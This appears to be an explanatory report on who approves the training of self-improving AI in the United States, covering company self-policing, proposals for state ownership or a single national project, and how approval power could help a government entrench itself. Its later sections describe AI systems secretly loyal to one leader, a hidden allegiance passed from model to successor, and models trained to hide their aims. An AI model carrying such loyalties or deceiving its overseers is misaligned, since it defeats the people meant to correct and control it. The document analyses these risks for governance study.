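# Executive control over the approval of self-improving AI, and the risk of a state monopoly

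## Who approves the training of self-improving AI today

Self-improving AI does a substantial share of the research and engineering behind the next, more capable AI, a process also called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They all use their own models in this work to some degree. Each new model affects how soon the next one arrives, so the decision to train a successor matters more than an ordinary product decision. Approval power is the power to permit, delay, set conditions on or forbid that training or the release of the resulting model. In the United States, where most frontier developers are based, the companies hold most of this power themselves.

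There is no sharp line where self-improvement begins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) describes a spectrum. At one end, developers use models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data, as they have for years. At the other end, which he calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. He writes that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

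### How a successor model is made

Researchers start work on a new model by training many small ones, varying the training data or the network's design, and measuring which changes help. Performance tends to improve in a fairly regular way as computing power grows, so results from small runs guide the choices for a large one.

A large training run has two main phases. In pretraining, a network predicts what comes next in enormous quantities of text and other data. After each batch, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights, the vast number of values that determine its predictions, to reduce its errors. This phase can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers then train the network further on worked examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. They save copies of the weights, called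 checkpoints, along the way, so the model can be examined long before the run ends.

Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, then test the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior. At about the same time, employees often start using it to write software or run the next round of experiments. The developer releases the model to customers last, and can postpone that step or skip it. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, even if it never goes on sale.

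AI now does part of the work at several of these stages. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models write most of the code at major AI companies. They can also build datasets and search for improvements on a metric that someone else has defined, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by Owen and Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. Models have more difficulty carrying a project from a new idea to a working method. Owen and Bye tested whether recent models could invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and the best of them achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The test covered only one technique, and models could do poorly on it yet still greatly speed up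 the engineering around ideas that people supply.

### How much AI speeds up the work

The fullest outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a research group that evaluates AI models, and its staff examined Anthropic from within for eleven weeks, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

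METR's main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests that this last difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

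Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain the faster pace. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% figure is the least certain in the assessment and the most important for self-improvement. Outsiders cannot check how METR reached it because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Lorica adds that much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to messier work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

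Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research and development in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article on the findings. Yet by November 30 Google DeepMind was crediting recursive self-improvement for Gemini's advances, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, which also reported that AI agents controlled part of the computing resources for developing the next versions.

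These accounts are partly compatible, since METR studied one company, Google DeepMind judged another, and a laboratory can automate much of its coding before its overall rate of progress changes. The safest reading is that AI has sped up research considerably at one or more frontier developers, though outsiders cannot determine by how much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks similar quantities, including agent use, experiments and lines of code changed, and describes the agents' performance as uneven. In each case the company controls the underlying data, so a government that wanted to approve training runs would depend on the applicants for most of its information about those runs.

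### Four points at which consent could apply

An approver could step in before training, during training, before internal use or before public release. At each later point, more evidence is available, but a refusal can prevent less.

| Point of consent | What the approver could examine | What a refusal would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A plan: computing power, data, security, predicted abilities | The creation of the model |
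| During training | Checkpoints and early test results | Further training, though the checkpoints remain |
| Before internal use | The finished model and its test results | Work by the model inside the company, including work on its successor |
| Before public release | The finished model and the company's experience of using it | Sale and public access |

Anyone approving a model before training must rely on a forecast, because the model does not yet exist. Approval during training requires someone with access to the checkpoints. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators for a related purpose. These outsiders would have roughly the same access as an employee and would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as described. He also suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer could use a significantly stronger model internally to improve future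 ones.

Public release is the easiest of the four to police, because everyone can see a product launch, but refusing it does the least to slow self-improvement. If a government forbids a company to release a new model, the company still has the weights. Its staff can set thousands of copies to writing code and running experiments, then use the results to train a stronger successor, which the government may also keep off the market. The gap between the best private model and the best public one would grow while the public saw no new product. A ban on release would have some indirect effect on the next training run, because the company would have less revenue to spend on chips, but a company with rich investors could cover the loss for a while.

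AI companies already have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones, according to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Wildeford says the acceleration in AI R&D shows up only when those models are counted. According to Mowshowitz, recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

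Control before training reaches much further than a veto over release, which decides only who may buy the model. If the approver refuses to allow training, nobody gets the model, including the company's own researchers and any agency that might have wanted to use it. An approver that approves one developer and refuses another decides who will possess the most capable AI.

Amodei wants government to be able to block commercial releases, as well as internal training and deployment, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. It would do so under a defined administrative process that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that any process can prevent them, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputed cases. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026)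 still supports the power because he considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities in the public interest. He would prefer to limit the computing power that developers may use for AI research, which would not require an official to judge each model. This disagreement matters because the more an approval depends on judgment, the more room an official has to favor or punish an applicant while citing safety as the reason.

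### Decisions inside companies

No US statute requires a frontier developer to get approval before starting a training run. Executive Order 14409 concerns tests of certain models before release, and bills that would create training permits have not become law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence." Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and relies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

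Anthropic's conduct in the autumn of 2026 shows how such self-policing works at a company that takes it seriously. Its safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects a dramatic speed-up. In August Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models as of July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote after reading her colleagues' assessment that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold looked to have been crossed (quoted by Mowshowitz). On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this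 on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Outside scrutiny had some influence here, since METR had deep access and published its disagreement. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, decided when it had met that threshold, and had the right to redact the evidence, while METR had no power to order a halt.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision, according to the paragraph reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are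 rarely more than a few months apart. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the same page, pointed to another sacrifice described in the essay, the move of a significant number of Anthropic's researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety.

Lifland estimates a far smaller effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The two judgments are about different effects. A six-week delay can make a company lose its place in a close race yet hardly change when anyone reaches a given capability, because research continues while the large training run is on hold.

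In the same model, restricting internal use causes a longer delay than starting one training run late. Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for AI research. Lifland estimates that applying this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These are all medians of wide distributions, from forecasters who favor a pause, and the exact figures deserve little trust. The ordering is more believable, because keeping a strong model away from the researchers who would use it delays its successor more directly.

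### Company, executive, legislature and court

If the decision moves from companies to the state, some branch of the state has to make it. Most democracies divide public power among a legislature, which makes law and grants money, an executive, which carries out the law and commands the armed forces, and courts, which settle what the law means and can stop officials who break it. The US separates these branches unusually strictly. Voters choose the president and Congress separately, and the president can direct federal agencies by executive order but needs authority from the Constitution or a statute. Congress can change the statutes, though it needs two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. Judges act only when someone brings a case, often months after the event. The executive can act within days and controls the intelligence services and technical agencies that would have to evaluate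 a model, so it is the natural candidate to run an approval system. But it also controls soldiers and prosecutors, and its leader may want to stay in office.

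## Proposals for governments to own, merge or direct AI developers

Some proposals go beyond having the executive approve or refuse companies' training runs, and would have the state own part of a developer, merge several developers into one project, or run the training itself. Owning shares in a company does not necessarily give a government a say in its next training run. A government could also control training without owning any shares, by controlling all the chips the run needs. The proposals below are ordered roughly from least state control to most.

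| Proposal | Who owns the developers | Who controls the chips | Who decides on the next training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stakes | Private investors, with a small state share | The companies | The companies |
| Soft nationalization | Private investors | The companies, within government rules | The companies, until the state requires its consent |
| Public laboratories | The state, if the companies fail | Regulated public utilities | A public agency that Congress oversees |
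| Allied partnership | Private investors, as partners of several states | The partnership, which gets the newest chips first | Probably the US government, after consulting its partners |
| Single national project | The state, private contractors or both | The state | Officials or a board inside the project |

### Minority stakes

On June 5, 2026, President Trump said that the federal government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI would donate the shares to start a "Public Wealth Fund." A person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic was not in talks about a stake.

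By July the preliminary proposal was for each leading US developer to give 5% of its equity to a single government investment vehicle. The vehicle might resemble the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% of the company would be worth $42.6 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). The administration had already acquired 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, but the AI plan would probably need an act of Congress. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism for the plan existed.

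A government with a 5% stake could not outvote the other shareholders, so the company would keep its chips and continue to decide what to train. Supporters still expect a stake to give the government leverage over how companies deploy their models, though most of that leverage would be informal. The government would also have a conflict of interest, because it would profit from companies it regulates. If the same executive decided which models could be sold, it could raise the value of its holding by approving the company's models or by rejecting those of a competitor in which it had no stake.

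In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that the companies may accept this as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger public share, 50% of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If those shares carried ordinary votes, the government could block any decision that went to shareholders, and could probably influence who sat on the board that approves the training budget.

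### Soft nationalization

A government can also gain control of AI developers without owning them. In August 2024 Cheng and Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that the United States would do this through "soft nationalization", their term for gradual control by means of rules, contracts and security requirements. They listed thirteen groups of measures, ranging from mild to severe. Oversight could range from monitoring to permanent government liaisons inside the company. Limits on development could range from a duty to disclose large training runs, to required approval before each run, to a ban. They expected officials to add measures as security worries grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

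Later events partly support this. By July 2026 the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners. Export controls had also held up Anthropic's advanced Claude models until the government lifted them after intense negotiations, NBC Palm Springs reported. Neither step involved ownership, and the 2024 list included government approval of customers.

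The forecast was less accurate on two points. Cheng and Katzke expected that the government would by default avoid holding back American AI research unless rivals such as China agreed to similar limits. The executive slowed two leading developers without such an agreement, although it did so by delaying their releases, which affects research only indirectly. Government control has also not grown steadily, since the government withdrew one of its strongest measures after negotiating with the company involved.

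By December 2026 the government had not required approval before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how it might come to do so. Companies would first notify the government of a planned frontier run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for a regulator's approval. A company that refused to take part would lose the right to build up large stocks of advanced chips. The state would then have the power to approve training, but the companies' owners, staff and data centers would not change.

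### Public laboratories for companies that fail

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose full public ownership, but only if the financial markets turn against the companies. They would split each failed company in two. The part that invents and improves models would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The part that runs the data centers would operate like an electricity or water utility, under local or regional ownership and with strict rules on fees. Investors would not get a generous payout, and researchers' pay would fall to civil-service levels.

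Schneier and Sanders want to limit the resources used for training according to the cost and benefit to the public, rather than have rival companies duplicate each other's runs. Deciding on the next training run would then be partly a decision about public spending. They note that Congress already manages a research portfolio of about $200 billion, and that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI laboratories.

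A federal laboratory would normally sit within the executive, so Congress would have to write its own role into the founding statute and the budget. Local ownership of the computing might be the better safeguard, since the laboratory would need the cooperation of utilities that the president does not direct for any very large run. But the plan would leave any surviving private developers free to compete. It also doesn't address artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people in all kinds of intellectual work. Schneier and Sanders consider AGI a fanciful goal, so they offer no procedure for deciding whether a model should help to build its successor.

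The condition Schneier and Sanders set had not been met when they wrote in August, and they concede that they do not know when the two companies might fail. Both had filed to go public in June, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations.

### A partnership of allied states

Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States would share the cost of frontier training with allies such as the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and with companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI," after the European physics laboratory where countries jointly fund particle accelerators. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter program is a better comparison, because frontier AI has military uses and the partners would want to keep rivals such as China out. The United States leads that program, and allies get access in tiers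 that reflect their contributions.

The partnership's members would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster with them, probably in the United States, and train one frontier model as a pilot. If that succeeded, they would do the same with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years. Later they would bring in the remaining private and national projects. Chip suppliers would sell their most advanced products to the partnership first, and might eventually sell them to no one else for a set period. The partnership could pass chips it no longer needed to licensed companies. Private developers outside it could train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. Belfield stresses that no one would ban them from training frontier models, though they would lack the chips to do so.

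Belfield considers giving the partners formal votes, but expects the United States to resist any system in which it could be deadlocked or outvoted. More likely, the United States would notify and consult the others, then make the decisions itself. Allies could still object or leave. Threatening to leave would give them some leverage, because the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and above all Taiwan. But several of these countries rely on the United States for their defense, and Belfield doubts they could easily do without it.

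The same paper contains a stronger check, in a separate plan for a treaty on advanced chips. The chips could carry a cryptographic lock that blocked a training run until every party had signed off on it. Each party would then have a veto, even if a government seized the chips. Engineers would still have to develop the lock and build it into future chips.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project ranks first on five, including legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, while the national project leads only on security and the private one only on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgments and are not based on measurements. Belfield acknowledges that the allied project would concentrate power. In 2024 only four or five technology giants and their partners could work at the frontier, and the plan would take the world "from perhaps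 four projects to perhaps one." Belfield replies that rising costs are concentrating power anyway, and that Congress and the courts would need strong means of scrutinizing the partnership. Most of that scrutiny would therefore fall to American institutions, since the allied partners would have little formal authority.

### A single national project

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government AI program resembling the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb. He argued that the national security state would take over AGI development because of its importance to military power. He expected that sometime between late 2026 and 2028, a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be built at record speed. He called this "The Project"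 and presented it mainly as a forecast of what would happen "whether we like it or not."

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). In December 2026, when Aschenbrenner's window opened, the companies still ran frontier development.

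Cost is one obstacle. Cheng and Katzke pointed out that several of the laboratories belonged to companies worth more than a trillion dollars that had built their long-term plans around AI. Belfield expects that buying the developers at market price would cost trillions and that seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. The US government also has little recent experience of running anything on this scale.

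A government may not need to take control of AI developers. Armed forces depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, but governments leave most of that production to private industry and protect only the last few steps, such as the design of a particular bomber. If a frontier model resembles electricity, and becomes a weapon only after much further secret work, the state can protect that work and leave general training in private hands. The comparison weakens as models become able to carry out a cyberattack or build a better model with little further work. The training run itself then produces the dangerous capability, which gives the state a stronger motive to control it.

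Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a single project under direct US government control could make decisions, without taking a position on whether it should exist. Congress would first create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority. One model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no party may fill more than three seats. That board can only make recommendations, whereas the proposed board could block a run.

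Before each major step, the technical staff would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The board would vote before and after pretraining, before anyone used the finished model inside the project, and before the model gained access to more systems, data or computing power. These votes would cover internal use, which a veto over public release would not.

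Between votes, staff would report to the board at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could stop a run through one designated colleague. Extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order an immediate halt. Because the data center would have no outside network connection, that order would go to a designated person in the project.

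For self-improvement, the board would have to approve a plan that limited how much authority the project could give to AI researchers. The project would also cap how much its own models could speed up the work. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours on review to keep pace. She accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so following her rules would probably mean long pauses.

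Formally, the president could stop a run but could not start one without the board. In practice, that limit would depend on the board members, whom the president would appoint and might be able to dismiss. Hastings-Woodhouse restricts the board to technical safety as far as possible and leaves strategic uses of the AI to the wider government. She lists an internal coup among the emergencies to plan for and suggests responding with shutdowns or military intervention, but she leaves the general problem of concentrated power outside the scope of her paper. Military intervention would be of little use if the president led the coup. Her rules therefore protect better against a reckless project than against a disloyal head of government.

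### How a state could absorb the computing power

A government could end private frontier training without buying any company, by a route Hastings-Woodhouse describes in a footnote. Under the Defense Production Act, the executive can compel companies to accept contracts it considers necessary for national defense. The act also gives the president some authority over the distribution of materials, services and facilities needed for such work.

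The executive would begin by placing very large orders for advanced chips and data-center capacity for its own project. Suppliers would have to fill those orders before serving anyone else. If the orders took up enough of the supply, no other developer could get the computing power for a frontier training run. The private companies would keep their shareholders, employees and existing models. No law would forbid them to train a new model, and they would have no refused application to challenge in court.

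Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a possible de facto ban, with results similar to nationalization. She adds that experts dispute whether it is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Belfield reads the statute more narrowly, mainly as a power to have government orders filled first. Even that may be enough when chips are scarce, because an order for most of a year's production leaves very little for other customers.

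The method would require funding from Congress, because the government would have to pay for what it ordered. It would also take time to work. Unless the executive claimed existing data centers as well, companies would keep the chips in them and fall behind only as newer chips went to the state project. A developer with a large stock of recent chips could keep improving its models for some time, especially if AI helped it use them efficiently.

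### One project or several

Several plans would replace many AI projects with one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that its publishers describe as rough, examines that step most fully. Supporters favor a single project because they expect it to improve security, eliminate the race among domestic companies, and leave more room to slow down.

Security matters because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had protections that would reliably stop criminal hackers, let alone a capable foreign state. Government-level protection would mean security clearances, travel restrictions and work in sealed rooms. Companies are unlikely to impose these on their staff unless their competitors must too. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. Forethought replies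 that a single project would also attract earlier and more serious attacks, and that the government could provide or require strong protection at several companies. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

Recent events give more support to the argument about racing. Amodei considered Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because its rivals were so close. A single project would have no domestic rival to overtake it during a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it could also set one threshold for stopping, without the risk that a less careful company would gain from the delay. Fewer projects might mean fewer chances for someone to build an AI they cannot control.

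Regulation could provide part of this benefit without a merger, since a rule that binds every developer also removes the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. Forethought adds that competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell products that customers trust. Teams inside a single project might also race each other.

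The effect on foreign rivals is harder to predict. The United States might lengthen its lead over China by pooling its chips, then use some of that lead to proceed more cautiously. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A merged project might also move more slowly because of bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas. A president who had justified the merger as a way to beat China could find it politically harder to pause when a pause mattered most. Keeping the projects separate would give foreign states less reason to see a national campaign against them, though they already watch American companies closely.

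The strongest argument for having several projects is that they limit the concentration of power. Rival developers employ people with the skill and motive to expose each other's misconduct, including hidden loyalties in a model that could help someone carry out a coup. Having several developers also makes outside measurement easier, because METR could compare Anthropic's models with those of other developers, which would be impossible with only one project. Competition pushes companies to sell strong models widely, whereas a single project could keep its best model for itself and the government. Forethought also expects a single project to become more closely tied to the executive, because a president can supervise one project more easily than many.

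A single project could have safeguards, such as limits on its legal powers or a duty to let many companies sell access to its models. Forethought worries that a project with enormous power could later ignore these policies, whereas competing companies must sell good products to survive. It concludes that the overall effect of centralizing is very unclear, but its tentative best guess is that centralizing would be harmful because it would concentrate power. Forethought has since published *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), on development by a group of governments, but does not currently plan to continue that work.

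In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rate a US national project as low risk for misuse by outsiders such as terrorists and criminals, but high risk for war, loss of control over AI and lasting authoritarian rule. They rate lightly regulated private development as high risk for misuse and loss of control, and medium risk for war and authoritarian rule. They would prefer governments to build the means for an international halt.

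Much of this debate concerns the number of projects, but the number of approvers matters too. Four companies that all need the same official's consent can still expose each other's faults and may still compete for customers, but they are much less independent if that official can stop any of them from training its next model. An executive with approval power could therefore gain some of the control that comes with a single project, even if the four companies remained separate and in business.

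### The objection to state control, and the replies

Adam Thierer rejects state ownership in all its forms in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees little difference in principle between outright ownership and softer versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships," because both rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. In his view, competition reveals which ideas work by letting many firms try and some of them fail, whereas officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He expects less innovation as a result and also fears for free speech. He would address the risks of AI with taxes or regulations that apply to everyone.

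Schneier and Sanders credit American public institutions with major advances in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. They also consider much of the current competition wasteful because the leading companies pay for separate training runs that produce similar models. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) bases his argument on AI's danger, comparing it to a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave in the hands of oligarchs.

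Barnett and Scher think Thierer's alternative will not last, because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes more important to armies and economies. They fear that companies will meanwhile release models that help people make biological weapons. The executive's interventions in 2026 support the prediction that governments will step in, but they do not show that state control would turn out well. Barnett and Scher's own ratings suggest that a national project could turn out very badly.

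Thierer's point about innovation is weaker for self-improving AI than for most technologies, because people who want an approver usually want it to slow some of the work, and only a handful of companies can compete at the frontier anyway. His worry about officials choosing among firms is harder to answer. It applies to a government that owns shares in one developer and regulates its rivals, and to one that decides who receives the newest chips. The general rules he favors could include a published safety test that every developer must pass before training. Such a test would still give the state approval power, but officials would have less freedom to use it for or against a particular company.

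## How control over approval could entrench a government

An official who decides which AI developers may train a new model can reward friends and punish critics. A head of government with the same power might use it to stay in office. Entrenchment means using the powers of an office to make it impossible or very hard for voters, a court or a legislature to remove the person who holds it.

Control over approval could entrench a government only if three conditions were all met. The executive would have to use that control to influence which advanced AI exists, how it behaves or who has access to it. It would then have to put the AI to work in the armed forces, the civil service or politics. And the AI would have to be good enough to replace people who might refuse to help.

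### Why rulers need cooperation

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes this dependence as a natural limit on power, because people can refuse. One of its examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the refusals exposed the order, and the public anger that followed helped end Nixon's presidency.

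Tom Davidson, who works at the research organization Forethought, discusses military coups in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he says the plotters' main task is to persuade the rest of the army that the coup has already succeeded. They capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy important buildings. Soldiers who dislike the plotters but don't know what their colleagues think will usually side with the apparent winner. A tenth of the army can therefore win even if a much larger part would have preferred the old government.

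In an executive coup, also called a self-coup, someone who already heads the state gradually removes the checks on their own power, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters. Davidson's fullest example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. He thinks established democracies are fairly safe from military coups but less safe from executive ones.

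Both kinds of coup need helpers. A president who wants to go further than the law allows has to offer supporters some justification and avoid orders they would find abhorrent. The rest of society can also refuse to cooperate after a coup. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana where military rulers eventually handed power back because so many people were dissatisfied with how they governed.

Davidson and his co-authors argue that sufficiently capable AI would end this dependence, because a leader could replace unwilling people with software and machines. They support this with a rough calculation. Epoch AI projects that by 2030 the largest AI company might have chips that perform about 10^23 operations per second. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. If AI needed as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between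 one million and ten billion copies of it. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for the average American worker.

The range is wide because it is uncertain how much useful work a given amount of computation can produce. But even a million copies, each working nearly five times as many hours as a person, would do more work than the US government's roughly two million civilian employees. The copies could screen intercepted messages or administer benefits from a data center, but they would need to control robots or drones to guard a building.

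Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to decisive capabilities. Control over approval would affect each differently.

### AI that is loyal to one leader

An AI system is "singularly loyal" if it serves one person or a small group above all else. In one scenario, Davidson and colleagues imagine a head of state who presses the armed forces to buy AI-controlled robots quickly during a confrontation with a rival power. As commander-in-chief, he insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which comes first. In another scenario, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch with minimal checks on legality. Some officials resign in protest, and AI takes over much of the government's work.

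Such a president would not need brilliant strategic advice to see the value of a loyal robot army. Davidson told AXRP that a coup might succeed even if only a tenth of the robots were loyal, as long as the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control over the military. But the framers did not foresee robot soldiers, and he is not confident that the text forbids an army of them from answering to one person.

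Approval power would give a president more leverage over developers. A company can turn down a military contract if it objects to the terms, but refusing is much harder when the same official also decides whether the company may train its next model. The executive could approve a training run on condition that the model treat presidential directives as binding. It could also require that the model never "obstruct lawful orders," which leaves open who decides what is lawful. If one developer's models refused orders they judged illegal, the executive could reject that developer and approve a more accommodating competitor.

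But approving an AI does not put it into the army or the civil service. For that, the president needs procurement officials, money from Congress and commanders who will accept it. An approver could also use conditions to guard against entrenchment, by requiring models to follow the law no matter who gives the order. Davidson and colleagues suggest that regulators could require approval for certain dangerous developments, so they do not consider the power harmful in every form.

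### Hidden loyalties

A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to create one. If AI had replaced most of the company's researchers, the chief executive could tell it to build a hidden allegiance into the next model, and few people would be around to notice. That model would help build its successor and pass the allegiance on, until a later model controlled military equipment.

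By 2025, researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues described this deception as basic and easy to discover. Making a model misbehave on a few chosen inputs is also much simpler than making one that pursues its master's interests flexibly in every situation.

The power to approve training does little to directly help officials plant a hidden loyalty in a model, because reading safety reports and signing approvals does not let them change its weights. They would need people inside the training process, which becomes plausible mainly if the state controls development so closely that officials effectively run the project.

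An approver could, however, make it harder to find a hidden loyalty that someone else had built into an AI. Davidson suggests that two independent developers' systems could audit each other, or that one company's AI could control a robot while another's could shut it down. These checks would fail if the executive had kept the second developer too far behind to understand what the first had built.

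Davidson doubts that a head of state would usually need to hide anything. A president can openly say that AI in the executive branch should follow presidential instructions, and fight for that position. Hidden loyalty therefore adds less to the case against executive approval than the other two risk factors.

### Exclusive access to the best AI

If everyone had equally capable AI, the opponents of a would-be autocrat could use it to resist. Davidson and colleagues worry that a few people could have much better systems than everyone else, especially for designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and political strategy. A gap could open between developers as training costs rise and self-improvement increases the leader's advantage. It could also open within a single developer if AI replaced the researchers who now need access to the strongest models, leaving only senior people with access. A head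 of state could then demand unrestricted access on grounds of national security.

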